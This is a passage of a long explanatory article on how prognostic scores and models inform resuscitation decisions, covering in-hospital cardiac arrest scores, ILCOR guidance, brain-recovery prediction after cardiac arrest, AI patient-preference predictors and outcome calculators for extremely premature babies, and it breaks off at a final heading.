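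Rubins and colleagues also calculated the score earlier, using only what staff knew on admission. The original study took several variables from the last hours before the arrest, so a doctor who has to talk to the patient days earlier can't use them. With the admission data, the area under the curve was 0.68, compared with 0.78 in the original study. Rubins and colleagues suggest merging the two lowest bands and telling anyone who scores 14 or more that the chance of a good outcome is about 1 in 20. The later data support this figure better than the original 0.9%.

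Newer scores count category 2 as a good outcome, which is closer to what many patients would accept. Karim, Piscator and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores for in-hospital cardiac arrest*, tested two of them, GO-FAR 2 and the Swedish PIHCA score, at three Swedish hospitals. The areas under the curve were 0.70 and 0.73. Overall, 28% of patients with complete records recovered well. Subtracting the published totals from one another shows how patients with low PIHCA estimates fared:

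| PIHCA estimate of a good outcome | Patients | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 33 | 4 (12%) |
| 3% to 5% | 24 | 2 (8%) |
| 5% to 10% | 77 | 9 (12%) |
| 10% to 15% | 61 | 12 (20%) |
| Above 15% | 316 | 112 (35%) |

Patients with a PIHCA estimate below 3% did as well as those with an estimate of 5% to 10%. The numbers are small, so the true rate of good recovery in the below-3% group could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%. But a doctor who wrote DNACPR orders for everyone in that group would have written them for four people who went on to recover well. Karim and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the score reflects accidental features of the patients used to build it. They couldn't check GO-FAR 2 fully, because its developers never published the constant that sets the overall level of its estimates and didn't answer requests for it.

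Two members of the team had developed PIHCA, but they still argue against fixed thresholds. They think doctors could consider either score alongside clinical judgement, and they prefer PIHCA because GO-FAR 2 needs liver tests that often aren't readily available in Swedish hospitals. That preference seems generous, because PIHCA distinguished badly between the patients for whom doctors are most likely to consider a DNACPR order.

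### ILCOR's advice

ILCOR reviewed 23 studies of 13 scores and made a strong recommendation against using any of them as the sole reason not to resuscitate an adult in hospital. The review found no studies of children. ILCOR made no recommendation for or against using a score to help discuss a do-not-resuscitate order, because nobody had studied what happens when doctors do this. ILCOR's *Supplemental Table S1* (2025) still lists the recommendation against sole use.

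ILCOR's main reason is that no score reliably identifies patients with no chance. As with stopping rules, the reviewers wanted at least 99% of flagged patients to have the predicted bad outcome, even at the low end of the margin of error. Even GO-FAR's original data do not meet this standard. Of patients scoring 24 or more, 99.2% did not recover well, but the margin of error extends down to 98.9%. In the later cohorts ILCOR reviewed, between 1.0% and 5.0% of such patients recovered well. The cut-off also misses most of the patients it is meant to find, flagging only 8% to 17% of those who died or survived with some impairment.

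Some other scores have perfect records based on very few patients. In a 1997 study of the pre-arrest morbidity score, no patient above the cut-off survived, but the confidence interval implies that only 11 patients scored that high. The Clinical Frailty Scale looks more promising, because no patient scoring above 4 survived and the cut-off flagged about half of all deaths. Its confidence interval implies about 40 flagged patients, and finding no survivors among that many is compatible with a true survival rate of up to 9%.

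All the studies were based on old records. ILCOR's draft for public comment, *Pre-arrest Prediction of Survival following In-hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Lauridsen, Djärv and colleagues, 2021), warns that such records can create self-fulfilling prophecies. Many of the older scores come from before 2000, when survival was lower. Every score that predicts good brain function uses factors that can change during a hospital stay, such as low blood pressure, so a DNACPR order based on one of these scores may be out of date within days.

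The recommendation is strong, even though ILCOR rates the evidence as very low in certainty, because the reviewers value avoiding a missed survivor far more than avoiding a failed attempt. In the threshold formula, they assume that the benefit of a survival, B, is far larger than the harm of a failed attempt, H. That assumption is reasonable when nobody has asked the patient, but it is a value judgement that a patient is free to reject.

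ILCOR accepts that a score predicting a very low chance could help a discussion, and it thinks a good score would probably make access to CPR fairer, for instance by reducing racial bias. Its advice only rules out using a score as the "sole reason" for an order, so a doctor who was already inclined to write one can add a score to the other reasons and still follow the advice, however much the score influenced the decision.

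### A model for patients facing surgery

Hospitals have often suspended a patient's existing DNACPR order on the day of an operation, because arrests during surgery happen in front of a trained team and often have a cause that the team can reverse. Chen, Justice and Allen (2025), in *Prediction of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcomes for Arrest in Surgical Settings*, built a model to inform this choice. Among 10.7 million non-cardiac operations at nearly 700 US hospitals, they found 6,405 patients who received CPR on the day of surgery, of whom 42% were alive after 30 days.

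The model uses 33 facts known before the operation. The most influential were the urgency of the operation and the anaesthetist's grading of the patient's overall health, which runs from 1 for a healthy person to 5 for someone who will probably die without the operation. The grading is informative on its own, since 78% of patients in the two healthiest classes survived, compared with 9% of those in class 5. Frailty mattered more than age for survival.

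Chen and colleagues preferred the version of the model that uses the same boosting method as SCARS-1. Its area under the curve was 0.80 for death within 30 days and 0.78 for discharge to somewhere other than home, such as a nursing facility. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.79 and 0.76, so machine learning again added little. Chen and colleagues had no other dataset to test the model on.

They also compared it with the risk calculator that surgeons already use to estimate the chance of dying after an operation. The calculator ranked the patients just as well, with an area under the curve of 0.80, but its average estimate of their risk of death was 15%, and 58% of them died. Its estimates are meant for everyone who has an operation, and most of those people never have a cardiac arrest. A patient who asked about her chances after CPR and was given the calculator's figure would be far too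 hopeful.

The new model is much better calibrated, but it can't identify hopeless cases. Of the patients it classified as likely to die, 23% survived. Chen and colleagues calculated that using the model would lead to better decisions than giving CPR to everyone or to no one, for people who would reconsider CPR at a risk of death between 10% and 90%. That range excludes people who would refuse CPR only if their chance of survival fell below 10%, and it excludes every threshold that writers on futility have proposed. The model is more useful to someone who would reconsider CPR at a 30% or 40% chance of survival.

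Chen and colleagues propose using it in these conversations. Doctors could use an estimate to show a patient with a DNACPR order that CPR in the operating theatre is less hopeless than she assumed, or to warn someone without an order what survival might involve. The second prediction needs care because it applies only to people who survive. A patient with a 40% chance of survival and, if she survives, a 50% chance of going somewhere other than home has only a 20% chance of returning home. Chen and colleagues say that doctors would need a properly designed way to explain such figures, which nobody has yet developed. They also suggest agreeing on a time-limited trial, in which the team resuscitates the patient, treats her for a set period and then reviews whether to continue. This makes sense because so much depends on the arrest itself. In an earlier study that included data from during the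 operation, CPR lasting more than an hour was the strongest predictor of death.

### The same 3% chance

Suppose a perfect score gave two patients a 3% chance of survival each. One is a 55-year-old man with advanced cancer who would accept broken ribs and a week on a ventilator for any chance of being there when his first grandchild is born next month. The other is an 88-year-old woman who has said for years that she wants to die quietly with her family in the room. By the threshold formula, an attempt at 3% is worthwhile for anyone who values survival at more than about 32 times the harm of a failed attempt. His ratio might be in the hundreds and hers might be 10, so he should have CPR and she should have a DNACPR order, though neither is mistaken about the facts.

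A score can't settle the order because it supplies only p, but it can change what people choose. Karim and colleagues cite evidence that patients considerably overestimate their chances and are strongly influenced by the figures doctors give them. The figure's accuracy matters even for someone with settled views. A ratio of 10 implies a threshold of about 9%. If the woman's true chance were 12%, as it was for patients with a PIHCA prediction below 3%, the formula would favour an attempt even for her.

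She might also want to know which outcome the 3% refers to. If it is a GO-FAR estimate, it leaves out the chance of surviving with a weak arm or a poor memory. She may consider survival in that condition well worth having, or she may dread it.

Rubins and colleagues want the doctor to ask about the patient's values before making a recommendation. They would have doctors raise the subject again after 48 hours with patients who have a low chance of recovering well and no do-not-resuscitate order, because only 12.5% of patients whose hearts stopped later than that recovered well, compared with 23.3% of those whose hearts stopped earlier. The patient can reject both the score and the recommendation, but the law where she lives determines whether doctors must consult her and whether they can write the order against her wishes. *Do-not-attempt-resuscitation decision making* reports that physicians'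 recommendations differ from GO-FAR's predictions. This could mean that the doctors forecast badly, but even excellent forecasters would probably make recommendations that differ somewhat from the predictions if they were listening to their patients.

### Software that predicts what the patient would want

Many patients are too ill or confused to say what they want by the time anyone asks. A surrogate then has to guess, and often guesses wrong. Several groups have therefore proposed software to estimate the patient's preference, either alongside the chance of survival or instead of it.

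In *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at a university hospital about how they decide whether a patient should receive CPR. Staff said they knew too little about patients' wishes, were short of time and let personal bias affect their decisions. Many were open to help from AI. The paper proposes a model of how such help could work and lists conditions that developers should meet first, but it doesn't test a working system. The AI would only support the decision, so clinicians could disregard its output.

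The interviews suggest a problem with using the resuscitation decisions already in hospital records, the most obvious source of training data. If staff often make these decisions in a hurry and without knowing what the patient wants, software trained on them will learn what doctors tend to write down. Its predictions could then look accurate simply because they match the records. Developers could avoid this by surveying people about their wishes, although people may choose differently in a hospital bed.

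An older proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use surveys of this kind to infer a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. Critics objected that this fails to respect the patient as an individual, even if its predictions are correct more often than relatives' guesses. For example, an 88-year-old woman may have her own reasons for wanting CPR, although most women her age don't want it.

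Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose adapting a large language model to an individual patient, using material such as her past treatment decisions, medical records, emails and social media posts, so that the prediction draws on her own values rather than those of people who resemble her. They argue that current technology makes this feasible, but they had not built the predictor or tested it on patients. They present it mainly as a help to surrogates, who often find it agonising to decide alone, and a surrogate who knew the patient would want something else could reject its prediction.

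The reply only partly answers the complaint about the wrong kind of data. A healthy 60-year-old's messages to her friends about hospitals are evidence of her views, but they aren't a decision about CPR. People also write for an audience. Defenders can fairly answer that a daughter's memory of a dinner conversation has the same faults, and that the software should be compared with surrogates, who are often wrong. Privacy is another concern, since few people would want a hospital to search their emails without permission. Asking in advance would deal with that, but anyone well enough to give permission could also say whether she wants CPR. The software would help most when her answer didn't foresee the situation she ended up in.

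By 2025 at least one hospital had approved research on using AI to predict patients' preferences. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (October 2025) describes the work of Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, an AI researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, part of the University of Washington's health system. He planned to make the predictions from data the hospital already collects, such as injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic details. Later versions might add recorded conversations. The project was still conceptual, and researchers told Ars Technica that no hospital had yet put an AI surrogate into use. A university spokesperson said that much work remained and that any such system would have to pass several stages of review.

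Emily Moin, an intensive care physician, objected in an interview with Ars Technica that people form these preferences in response to their circumstances, so software may have no fixed answer to find. Someone who said at 60 that she would never accept a ventilator may accept one at 75. The same problem affects written instructions and relatives' memories, but a doctor can see how old a written instruction is, while a software prediction appears to describe what the patient wants today.

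Testing the software is even harder. Ahmad acknowledged that he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. If the software predicts that a patient would refuse CPR and the team withholds it, she dies and can't be asked. The patients who can answer were treated and survived, and they may be more grateful for the treatment than they would have expected. A developer could instead ask healthy people what they would want, then have both the software and their relatives predict the answers. This would at least show whether the software is more accurate than the relatives.

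## Predicting brain recovery after the heart restarts

About 80% of patients whose hearts restart remain in a coma, and nearly two-thirds eventually die of brain injury, according to *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*. Most of these deaths happen after doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment because they expect the patient to die anyway or survive with severe brain damage. Only a minority happen because the whole brain has stopped working.

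The brain stem, which controls breathing, withstands a lack of oxygen better than the parts of the brain that support thought and awareness. A patient with devastating brain damage may therefore start to breathe unaided and then live for years in a vegetative state, awake at times but unaware. While the patient still needs a ventilator, turning it off usually leads to death. Some doctors call this period the "window of opportunity for death", and it can make families and staff feel they must decide quickly.

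Where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, more patients survive in a vegetative state. In an Italian study, 61 of 195 survivors were in this condition six months after their arrests, compared with 1 of 243 in a northern European study. A patient may therefore survive in a state they would have dreaded if the forecast is too hopeful, or die when they would have recovered if it is too pessimistic.

### The European algorithm

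Doctors in Europe have a standard procedure for predicting brain recovery after the heart restarts. The current version is in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025), and Resuscitation Council UK publishes the same steps for British hospitals.

Doctors wait at least 72 hours after return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) before drawing any conclusion about the brain, and they stop sedatives early enough for the drugs to clear. Clearance usually takes at least 24 hours even with propofol, which is short-acting, and much longer if the kidneys or liver are failing. Doctors also have to rule out low body temperature, very low blood pressure and severe infection, any of which can make a brain seem more damaged than it is.

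They then examine the patient. Anyone who isn't awake and obeying commands goes on to the next step. The 2021 version covered only patients whose best response to pain was an abnormal bending of the arm or weaker, so it left out most of those who would recover.

Next, doctors count unfavourable signs. A patient with at least two of the six below is very likely to have a poor outcome. A poor outcome usually means death, a vegetative state or dependence on others for basic daily care. The percentages come from *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*.

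| Unfavourable sign | When it counts | Share of patients with poor outcomes who have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils don't react to light and eyes don't blink when touched | 72 hours or later | About 20% |
| No signal reaches the brain's surface on either side when staff stimulate a nerve at the wrist | 24 hours or later | 30–65% |
| Brain-wave recording (EEG) is almost flat, or alternates between flat stretches and bursts | After 24 hours | About 30% at 24 hours and 20% at 36 hours |
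| Blood level of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release, is above 60 micrograms per litre | 48 or 72 hours | Varies with the day and the laboratory |
| Jerking all over the body continues for more than 30 minutes | Within 72 hours | 5–40% |
| Brain scan shows widespread damage | Ideally days 2–7 for MRI | 35–90% on MRI |

Requiring two unfavourable signs greatly reduces the risk of a mistake. Suppose that each of the six tests wrongly gives an unfavourable result in 2% of patients who would recover, and that the errors are independent. About 11% of those patients would have at least one unfavourable sign, but only about 0.6% would have two or more. Real errors aren't fully independent, because leftover sedation can flatten the EEG and suppress reflexes at the same time, so it is very important that the drugs clear before testing.

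If there are no unfavourable signs, doctors look for favourable ones: a purposeful movement in response to pain, a normal NSE level, continuous brain waves without abnormal discharges, or an MRI scan without signs of damage from lack of oxygen. In one large study, more than 60% of patients with at least one favourable sign and fewer than two unfavourable ones recovered well. The figure was more than 80% for patients with two favourable signs and no unfavourable ones.

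Sometimes the signs conflict. In one study, 3% of patients with an unfavourable sign and no favourable one recovered, compared with 11% of those with one of each. In another, 33 of 104 patients with one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable sign recovered well. A single unfavourable result is therefore weak evidence when another test is favourable. Doctors should suspect that one of the tests is wrong and keep treating the patient while they repeat the assessment.

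Clinicians should also keep watching patients who have too few signs to predict either a good or a poor recovery. The 2021 algorithm left almost half of patients in this group, and 21% of the group recovered. In three studies, between 22% and 34% of patients who woke did so at least 48 hours after sedation stopped, and most of these late wakers recovered well. One patient in another study woke on day 29.

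### Why the permitted error is so small

The European algorithm has no survival threshold. Its safety standard is the false-positive rate. Among patients who would recover well, this is the share whom the tests flag for a poor outcome, and ideally it is zero. Researchers who study ambulance rules usually measure instead the share of flagged patients who survive, and they accept 1%.

These standards are more similar than they look, because many more patients recover at this stage. Suppose that a quarter of comatose patients would recover and that the tests flag 58% of the rest. To keep recoveries among flagged patients at 1%, the tests could flag no more than 1.8% of those who would recover. Where 8% of patients survive, the universal ambulance rule could flag about 7% of survivors and still meet the 1% limit.

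An intensive care team can also usually wait and repeat the tests, so it has less excuse than an ambulance crew for acting on a doubtful result.

Many clinicians want an error rate much lower than 1.8%. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% said the false-positive rate for withdrawing treatment should be no more than 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a test meets this limit, researchers would need about 3,000 patients who recovered, none of whom the test had wrongly predicted to have a poor outcome. The three main validation studies of the 2021 algorithm found no false positives, but they included only 1,791 patients in total, counting those who did not recover. The confidence intervals for the false-positive rate extended as high as 3.7%, or one in 27 patients who recovered.

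The most convincing of these studies comes from a South Korean registry in which doctors withdrew treatment from only 12 patients (0.9%). *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* tested the algorithm, without the sign based on jerking, on 660 unconscious patients. Six months later, 108 had recovered well, and the algorithm had flagged none of them. It had flagged 58% of the others, or about 320 people. Since none of those 320 recovered well, the true rate of good recovery among flagged patients is probably no higher than about 1%.

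These results are less vulnerable to a self-fulfilling prophecy than most. A 2013 review found this risk in 64 of 73 studies of tests used after cardiac arrest. Korean doctors might still have treated patients less intensively when they expected them to do badly, but this seems unlikely to account for all 320.

Everyday practice can be less accurate than the validation studies suggest. When hospitals in a large international trial interpreted their own EEGs, unfavourable patterns had a specificity of only 93%, meaning that 7% of patients who recovered had been given an unfavourable reading. The second sign protects these patients only if staff interpret the other tests more carefully.

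### How many people might have recovered?

Doctors have often withdrawn treatment before 72 hours, despite advice not to. The best-known estimate of the consequences is in *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis* (Elmer, Torres and colleagues, 2016), which used data on 4,265 North American adults who had been resuscitated outside hospital and were still alive an hour after admission. Withdrawal within 72 hours based on a poor neurological prognosis accounted for about a third of the deaths in hospital.

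To estimate what would have happened without early withdrawal, Elmer and colleagues used facts recorded beforehand to calculate each patient's probability of having treatment withdrawn early. They matched patients whose treatment was withdrawn early with patients who had a similar probability but whose treatment continued. They then fitted a statistical model to the second group and used it to predict outcomes for the first. The model predicted that 26% of the first group would have survived, and that 16% of the group would have survived with fairly good function. Elmer and colleagues estimated that early withdrawal was associated with about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, and thought that nearly 1,500 of these people might have recovered function.

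The 26% applies only to patients whose treatment was withdrawn early. NEJM Journal Watch describes it as a share of "patients with cardiac arrest", which would make the problem look far larger than it is.

The estimate assumes that matched patients had the same chance of recovery. If doctors stopped treatment early because of something the database didn't contain, such as a very poor brain scan, the patients who died were sicker than their matches and the estimate is too high. But doctors also withdrew treatment from some of the matched patients after 72 hours. If some of those patients would have recovered, the estimate is too low. I suspect the first problem is bigger, because doctors act on bedside findings.

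A later study, *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, used the same approach on an international registry. It compared 459 patients whose treatment stopped within three days with 1,162 whose treatment continued. Of the second group, 43% survived with good brain function, but many had been in better condition from the start. Among those who closely resembled the patients whose treatment stopped early, the figure was 21%. The researchers predicted that 19% of the first group, or about 87 people, would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued. This is close to the 2016 estimate, although any error caused by missing bedside findings would affect both studies.

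Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, used a different method that does take such findings into account. They asked 38 international experts to review the records of 1,431 patients who had died at a Pittsburgh hospital. Three or four experts saw each patient's scans and brain-wave recordings and could ask for more information. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

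| Estimated chance of waking and leaving hospital | At least one expert chose this | All experts chose this |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure is not the share of patients who would have recovered. If all 913 patients had a 1% chance of recovery, only about nine would have recovered. The figure also depends on the most hopeful expert in each group, so larger groups would probably have produced a higher figure. The typical estimate was below 1%, which suggests far fewer lost recoveries than the matched studies do.

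There are reasons to be careful with that comparison. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The 1,431 also included 564 people who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, although the paper's summary describes them all as dying after withdrawal. And half of the withdrawals for a poor brain forecast happened after 76 hours, whereas the matched studies looked only at earlier ones. (The experts were, however, even less hopeful about patients who died within 72 hours.)

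Among the Pittsburgh patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake. If a hospital withdrew treatment from everyone still unconscious at 72 hours, many patients who would have woken would die. The algorithm therefore requires two unfavourable signs as well as the 72-hour wait.

Hospitals differ widely in how closely they follow this advice. Across nine US hospitals, the rate of early withdrawal for neurological reasons ranged from 20% to 60%, and it was lower where doctors consulted neurologists more often. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was still uncertain.

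### Models that read brain waves and heart tracings

Specialists don't always agree on what an EEG shows, and software could make this part of the forecast more consistent. The 2023 PhysioNet challenge, an open competition in analysing medical signals, asked teams to predict recovery from coma after cardiac arrest. The organisers assembled EEG recordings from 1,020 patients at seven hospitals in the United States and Europe, along with basic facts such as age and first heart rhythm. Teams trained their models on about 60% of the patients, and the organisers kept the rest for testing.

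Each model's score was the largest share of poor outcomes it could flag while flagging no more than 5% of patients who recovered well. This measure suited the decision better than the area under the curve (AUC) would have. The best entry flagged close to 80% of poor outcomes.

That is an impressive result for research, but a 5% false-positive rate is 50 times the limit most of the surveyed clinicians wanted. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comatose patients would recover. The winning model would flag about 560 of the 700 others and 15 of the 300, so 2.6% of flagged patients would have recovered. In the Korean study, the European algorithm had a lower yield, 58%, but made no errors. Such a model might be useful as one sign among several, if it makes different mistakes from the other tests. The European guideline doesn't yet include automated EEG readings among its six signs, and recommends prospective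 studies at several hospitals first.

A newer model tries to produce a recovery forecast within minutes, using the electrocardiogram (ECG) that crews record after the heart restarts. In *Artificial intelligence applied to post-resuscitation ECGs for early prognostication* (2026), researchers in Lombardy, Italy, trained a neural network on images of these tracings, plus the patient's age, sex, first rhythm and the time between ROSC and the ECG. They had usable tracings from 976 patients, of whom 335 left hospital with good brain function.

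They tested the model on 78 patients:

| | Model predicted a poor outcome | Model predicted a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome or death | 37 | 6 |
| Good outcome | 9 | 26 |

The model flagged 37 of the 43 patients who did badly, a sensitivity of 86.1%. It also flagged 9 of the 35 who recovered well, so its specificity was 74.3%. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 46 flagged patients, about one in five of them would have lost a good recovery. Because the test included so few patients, the true false-positive rate could be between about 14% and 42%.

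Adding the ECG to the four basic facts raised the model's AUC only modestly, from 0.80 to 0.86. One of those facts, the time to the ECG, depends partly on the crew. An early ECG pushed the forecast towards a poor outcome, so a crew that recorded it quickly could make a patient's prospects look worse.

The Italian researchers propose using the model to help crews choose a hospital and plan care, not to decide when to withdraw treatment. They argue that overestimating the risk is safer for those purposes, since it may lead a crew to seek more advanced care, and that decisions about withdrawal call for models that err toward underestimating it. But a hospital team may find it hard to forget a gloomy forecast from the ambulance.

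### When past withdrawals become training data

The Italian model counts every death in hospital as a poor outcome, including any that followed a decision to withdraw treatment. Most models have to do something similar, because nobody knows what would have happened to those patients if treatment had continued.

The resulting bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that patients with a certain EEG pattern have a true chance of recovery p, and that doctors withdraw treatment from a share w of them, without being able to tell which ones would recover. The recovery rate in the records is then

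$$p_{\text{recorded}} = p(1 - w)$$

If 10% of a group of patients would recover with continued treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment from 90% of the group at random, the recorded recovery rate is 1%. A model trained on these records will predict 1%, and it will look well calibrated when researchers test it on other patients from the same hospitals. The bias is smaller if doctors are good at identifying patients who can't recover, but researchers can't tell from the records how good they are.

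The recovery rate in the Pittsburgh data depends heavily on how patients are labelled. Of 2,391 patients, 620 woke and left hospital, 340 had an observed poor outcome, and the other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery unknown. The recovery rate is 26% if a developer labels all 1,431 as poor outcomes, but 65% if the developer leaves them out. A model trained on the first set would probably underestimate patients' chances of recovery, and one trained on the second would probably greatly overestimate them.

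Elmer and colleagues discuss several remedies and find problems with each. Leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn produces a model that doctors can't properly apply, since they don't know in advance whose treatment they will withdraw. Assuming that every patient whose treatment was withdrawn very early would have recovered overcorrects. Researchers can ask hospitals to delay withdrawal and use standard tests, but hospitals often depart from such protocols. Data from places where withdrawal is rare are better, although doctors there may still withhold other treatments from patients they consider hopeless.

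They propose having experts judge the uncertain cases. In 518 of the 1,431, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%, so a developer could label those patients as poor outcomes with some confidence. The recovery rate among labelled patients would then be 42%, and 913 would remain unlabelled. A developer could also train on the experts' probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

This is probably the most practical remedy for old records, but it is labor-intensive and imperfect. Experts spent 1,032 hours reviewing one hospital's patients. Their own experience also came from patients whose treatment had often been withdrawn, so they may share some of the bias they are supposed to correct.

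Researchers can also hide a new test's results from the doctors treating the patient, so that they can't influence decisions to withdraw life support. Researchers have done this with blood tests. Hiding an EEG would be unethical because it may reveal seizures that doctors can treat, but researchers could show doctors the recording and hide only the model's forecast.

Neurofilament light chain, a protein from damaged nerve cells, has predicted outcomes better than NSE in several studies, but guidelines differ on whether to use it. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* says that doctors may reasonably consider high levels alongside other tests. The European guideline advises against using it for now, partly because there is no consistent cut-off across studies.

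### Who decides when the forecasts disagree

Neither the algorithm nor any of these models has authority to end treatment. Resuscitation Council UK advises doctors to discuss the forecast for brain recovery separately from the decision to withdraw treatment, because that decision also depends on the patient's age, other illnesses, the condition of other organs and what the patient would want.

Some researchers go further and have different people make the forecast and decide whether to withdraw treatment. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the forecast, but gives no recommendation about withdrawal. In a related study, *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the treating doctors decide about withdrawal, together with relatives or a legal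 representative where local law requires it. They may not withdraw treatment before 72 hours solely because of a poor forecast for brain recovery.

If a model predicts a poor outcome and the standard tests don't, the European algorithm gives doctors no basis for acting on the prediction, and they can override it by continuing treatment. If the model predicts a better outcome than the tests do, doctors could treat that as a reason to repeat the assessment, which would mean a few more days in intensive care.

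Doctors often disagree with one another too. In 47.9% of the Pittsburgh cases, experts who had seen the same information disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was below 1%. A family may therefore get a different answer from a second opinion, which the team has time to arrange.

Relatives may disagree with the doctors' forecast, or accept it and disagree about what should follow. A daughter might say that her father would refuse months of rehabilitation even for a fair chance of independence, or that he would want to live in almost any condition. Under the European guideline, doctors may consider withdrawing treatment when the forecast for the brain is uncertain or even favourable, and they may continue treatment when it is dismal. If the relatives and doctors still can't agree, local law determines whose view prevails.

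## Resuscitation of extremely premature babies

Doctors have only minutes to decide whether to resuscitate a baby born at 22 to 24 weeks of pregnancy, about four months early, whereas they can usually wait a few days and repeat the tests if they are unsure whether a comatose adult will recover. Babies this premature don't survive without active treatment, such as help with breathing. Those who receive only comfort care live for between a few minutes and several hours, according to *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026), from the British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM).

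Parents and doctors have to make much of the decision before the birth. Giving the mother a course of steroids improves the baby's chances, as does birth in a hospital with a neonatal intensive care unit, but neither helps unless doctors intend to treat the baby. A caesarean this early carries extra risks for the woman and her later pregnancies. The baby's condition in the first minutes is a poor guide to survival, so waiting to see how the baby looks is not a reliable way to decide.

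### The American outcome calculator

The US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) offers a free online calculator for babies born at 22 to 25 weeks. It grew out of Tyson, Parikh and colleagues' *Intensive Care for Extreme Prematurity* (2008), which found that gestational age alone is a crude guide. Among babies in intensive care, being a girl, being a singleton, exposure to steroids before birth and an extra 100 grams of birth weight each reduced the risk of death or impairment by about as much as an extra week in the womb. A singleton girl born at 23 weeks whose mother had steroids might therefore have better odds than a twin boy of the same weight born at 25 weeks whose mother had none.

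The calculator uses those four factors plus gestational age. Its first version was based on data from births from 1998 to 2003. The current version, announced in 2020, is based on nearly 5,000 births from 2006 to 2012, and researchers checked it on another 77,000 births up to 2016. It estimates survival and the chance of impairment at about two years of age, both for babies who receive active treatment and for all babies. It also shows how much survival varies between US hospitals.

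NICHD's *About the Data* shows what happened to the babies in the original sample:

| Predicted survival with treatment | Babies | Actively treated | Survivors among treated babies | Survivors with moderate to severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 63 | 0 | – | – |
| 6–10% | 284 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 11–20% | 282 | 90 | 9 (10%) | 78% |
| 21–40% | 596 | 523 | 155 (30%) | 52% |
| 41–60% | 988 | 976 | 478 (49%) | 37% |
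| 61–80% | 1,601 | 1,599 | 1,173 (73%) | 32% |
| Over 80% | 979 | 979 | 826 (84%) | 21% |

Of 100 babies given a 30% chance of survival with treatment by the calculator, about 70 would die, 23 of them on the day of birth (fourth row). Half of the babies who died after the day of birth lived for more than 11 days, so a failed attempt can mean weeks of intensive care. About 16 of the 30 survivors would have moderate to severe impairment, including two with profound impairment, such as being unable to lift their heads, and the other 14 would have no impairment at these levels. "Moderate" is broad here and includes any child who scores below 85 on a test of mental development, as roughly one in six children in the general population would.

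The top rows show how little anyone knows about the babies with the worst forecasts. Doctors actively treated only 6 of the 347 babies with a predicted survival of 10% or less. All six died, but that is compatible with a true survival rate of up to 39%. The estimates for these babies are mostly extrapolated from stronger babies. The 78% impairment rate in the third row evidently comes from nine children.

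NICHD warns users not to make the calculator the only basis for a decision or treat its output as a definitive prediction. The estimates describe large groups of babies and apply only within a few hours of birth. They are also getting old. *Validation of the Neonatal Research Network Extremely Preterm Birth Outcome Tool* (Saade, 2026) compared them with the outcomes of 56 births from a trial that recruited women between 2017 and 2021. Survival was slightly higher than predicted, and Saade concluded that the estimates remain valid. But with so few births, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.58, which is little better than guessing, to 0.87.

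### A newer model from England and Wales

Researchers have developed 144 models to predict death in extremely premature babies, but doctors use few of them, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Prognostic Models for Extremely Preterm Infants*. For a recent model, described in *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool for extremely preterm infants*, Kwok, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the records of 25,902 babies born at 23 to 27 weeks. They tried nine methods, including neural networks and the boosting method behind SCARS-1. The best AUC was 0.757, but they chose logistic regression, which scored 0.746, because doctors would find it easier to understand.

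In one worked example, a boy born at exactly 24 weeks weighs 600 grams, his mother has had no steroids and the hospital has no neonatal intensive care unit. The model estimates his risk of death at 70%. With a full course of steroids and birth in a hospital with such a unit, the estimate falls to 45%. Those two steps may not account for the whole difference, because women who miss out on steroids have often arrived in rapid labour or with complications, so their babies may differ in ways the model doesn't record.

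On the same English and Welsh records, the NICHD calculator had an AUC of 0.70, and the actual odds of death were about 30% lower than it predicted. Part of this gap arises because Kwok and colleagues' records leave out babies who died before admission to a neonatal unit, whereas the calculator's data include them. The calculator's AUC also covers only babies of up to 25 weeks, who are harder to rank by risk than a group that extends to 27 weeks.

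Both tools overestimated the risk for Black babies. In Saade's small sample, 87% of babies with Black mothers survived, compared with a predicted 63%. The size of the error is uncertain for both tools, but it could lead doctors to withhold treatment from a baby with a reasonable chance of survival. Kwok and colleagues say their tool needs more testing before doctors use it. It also doesn't cover babies born at 22 weeks, for whom the decisions are hardest.

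### How much depends on willingness to treat

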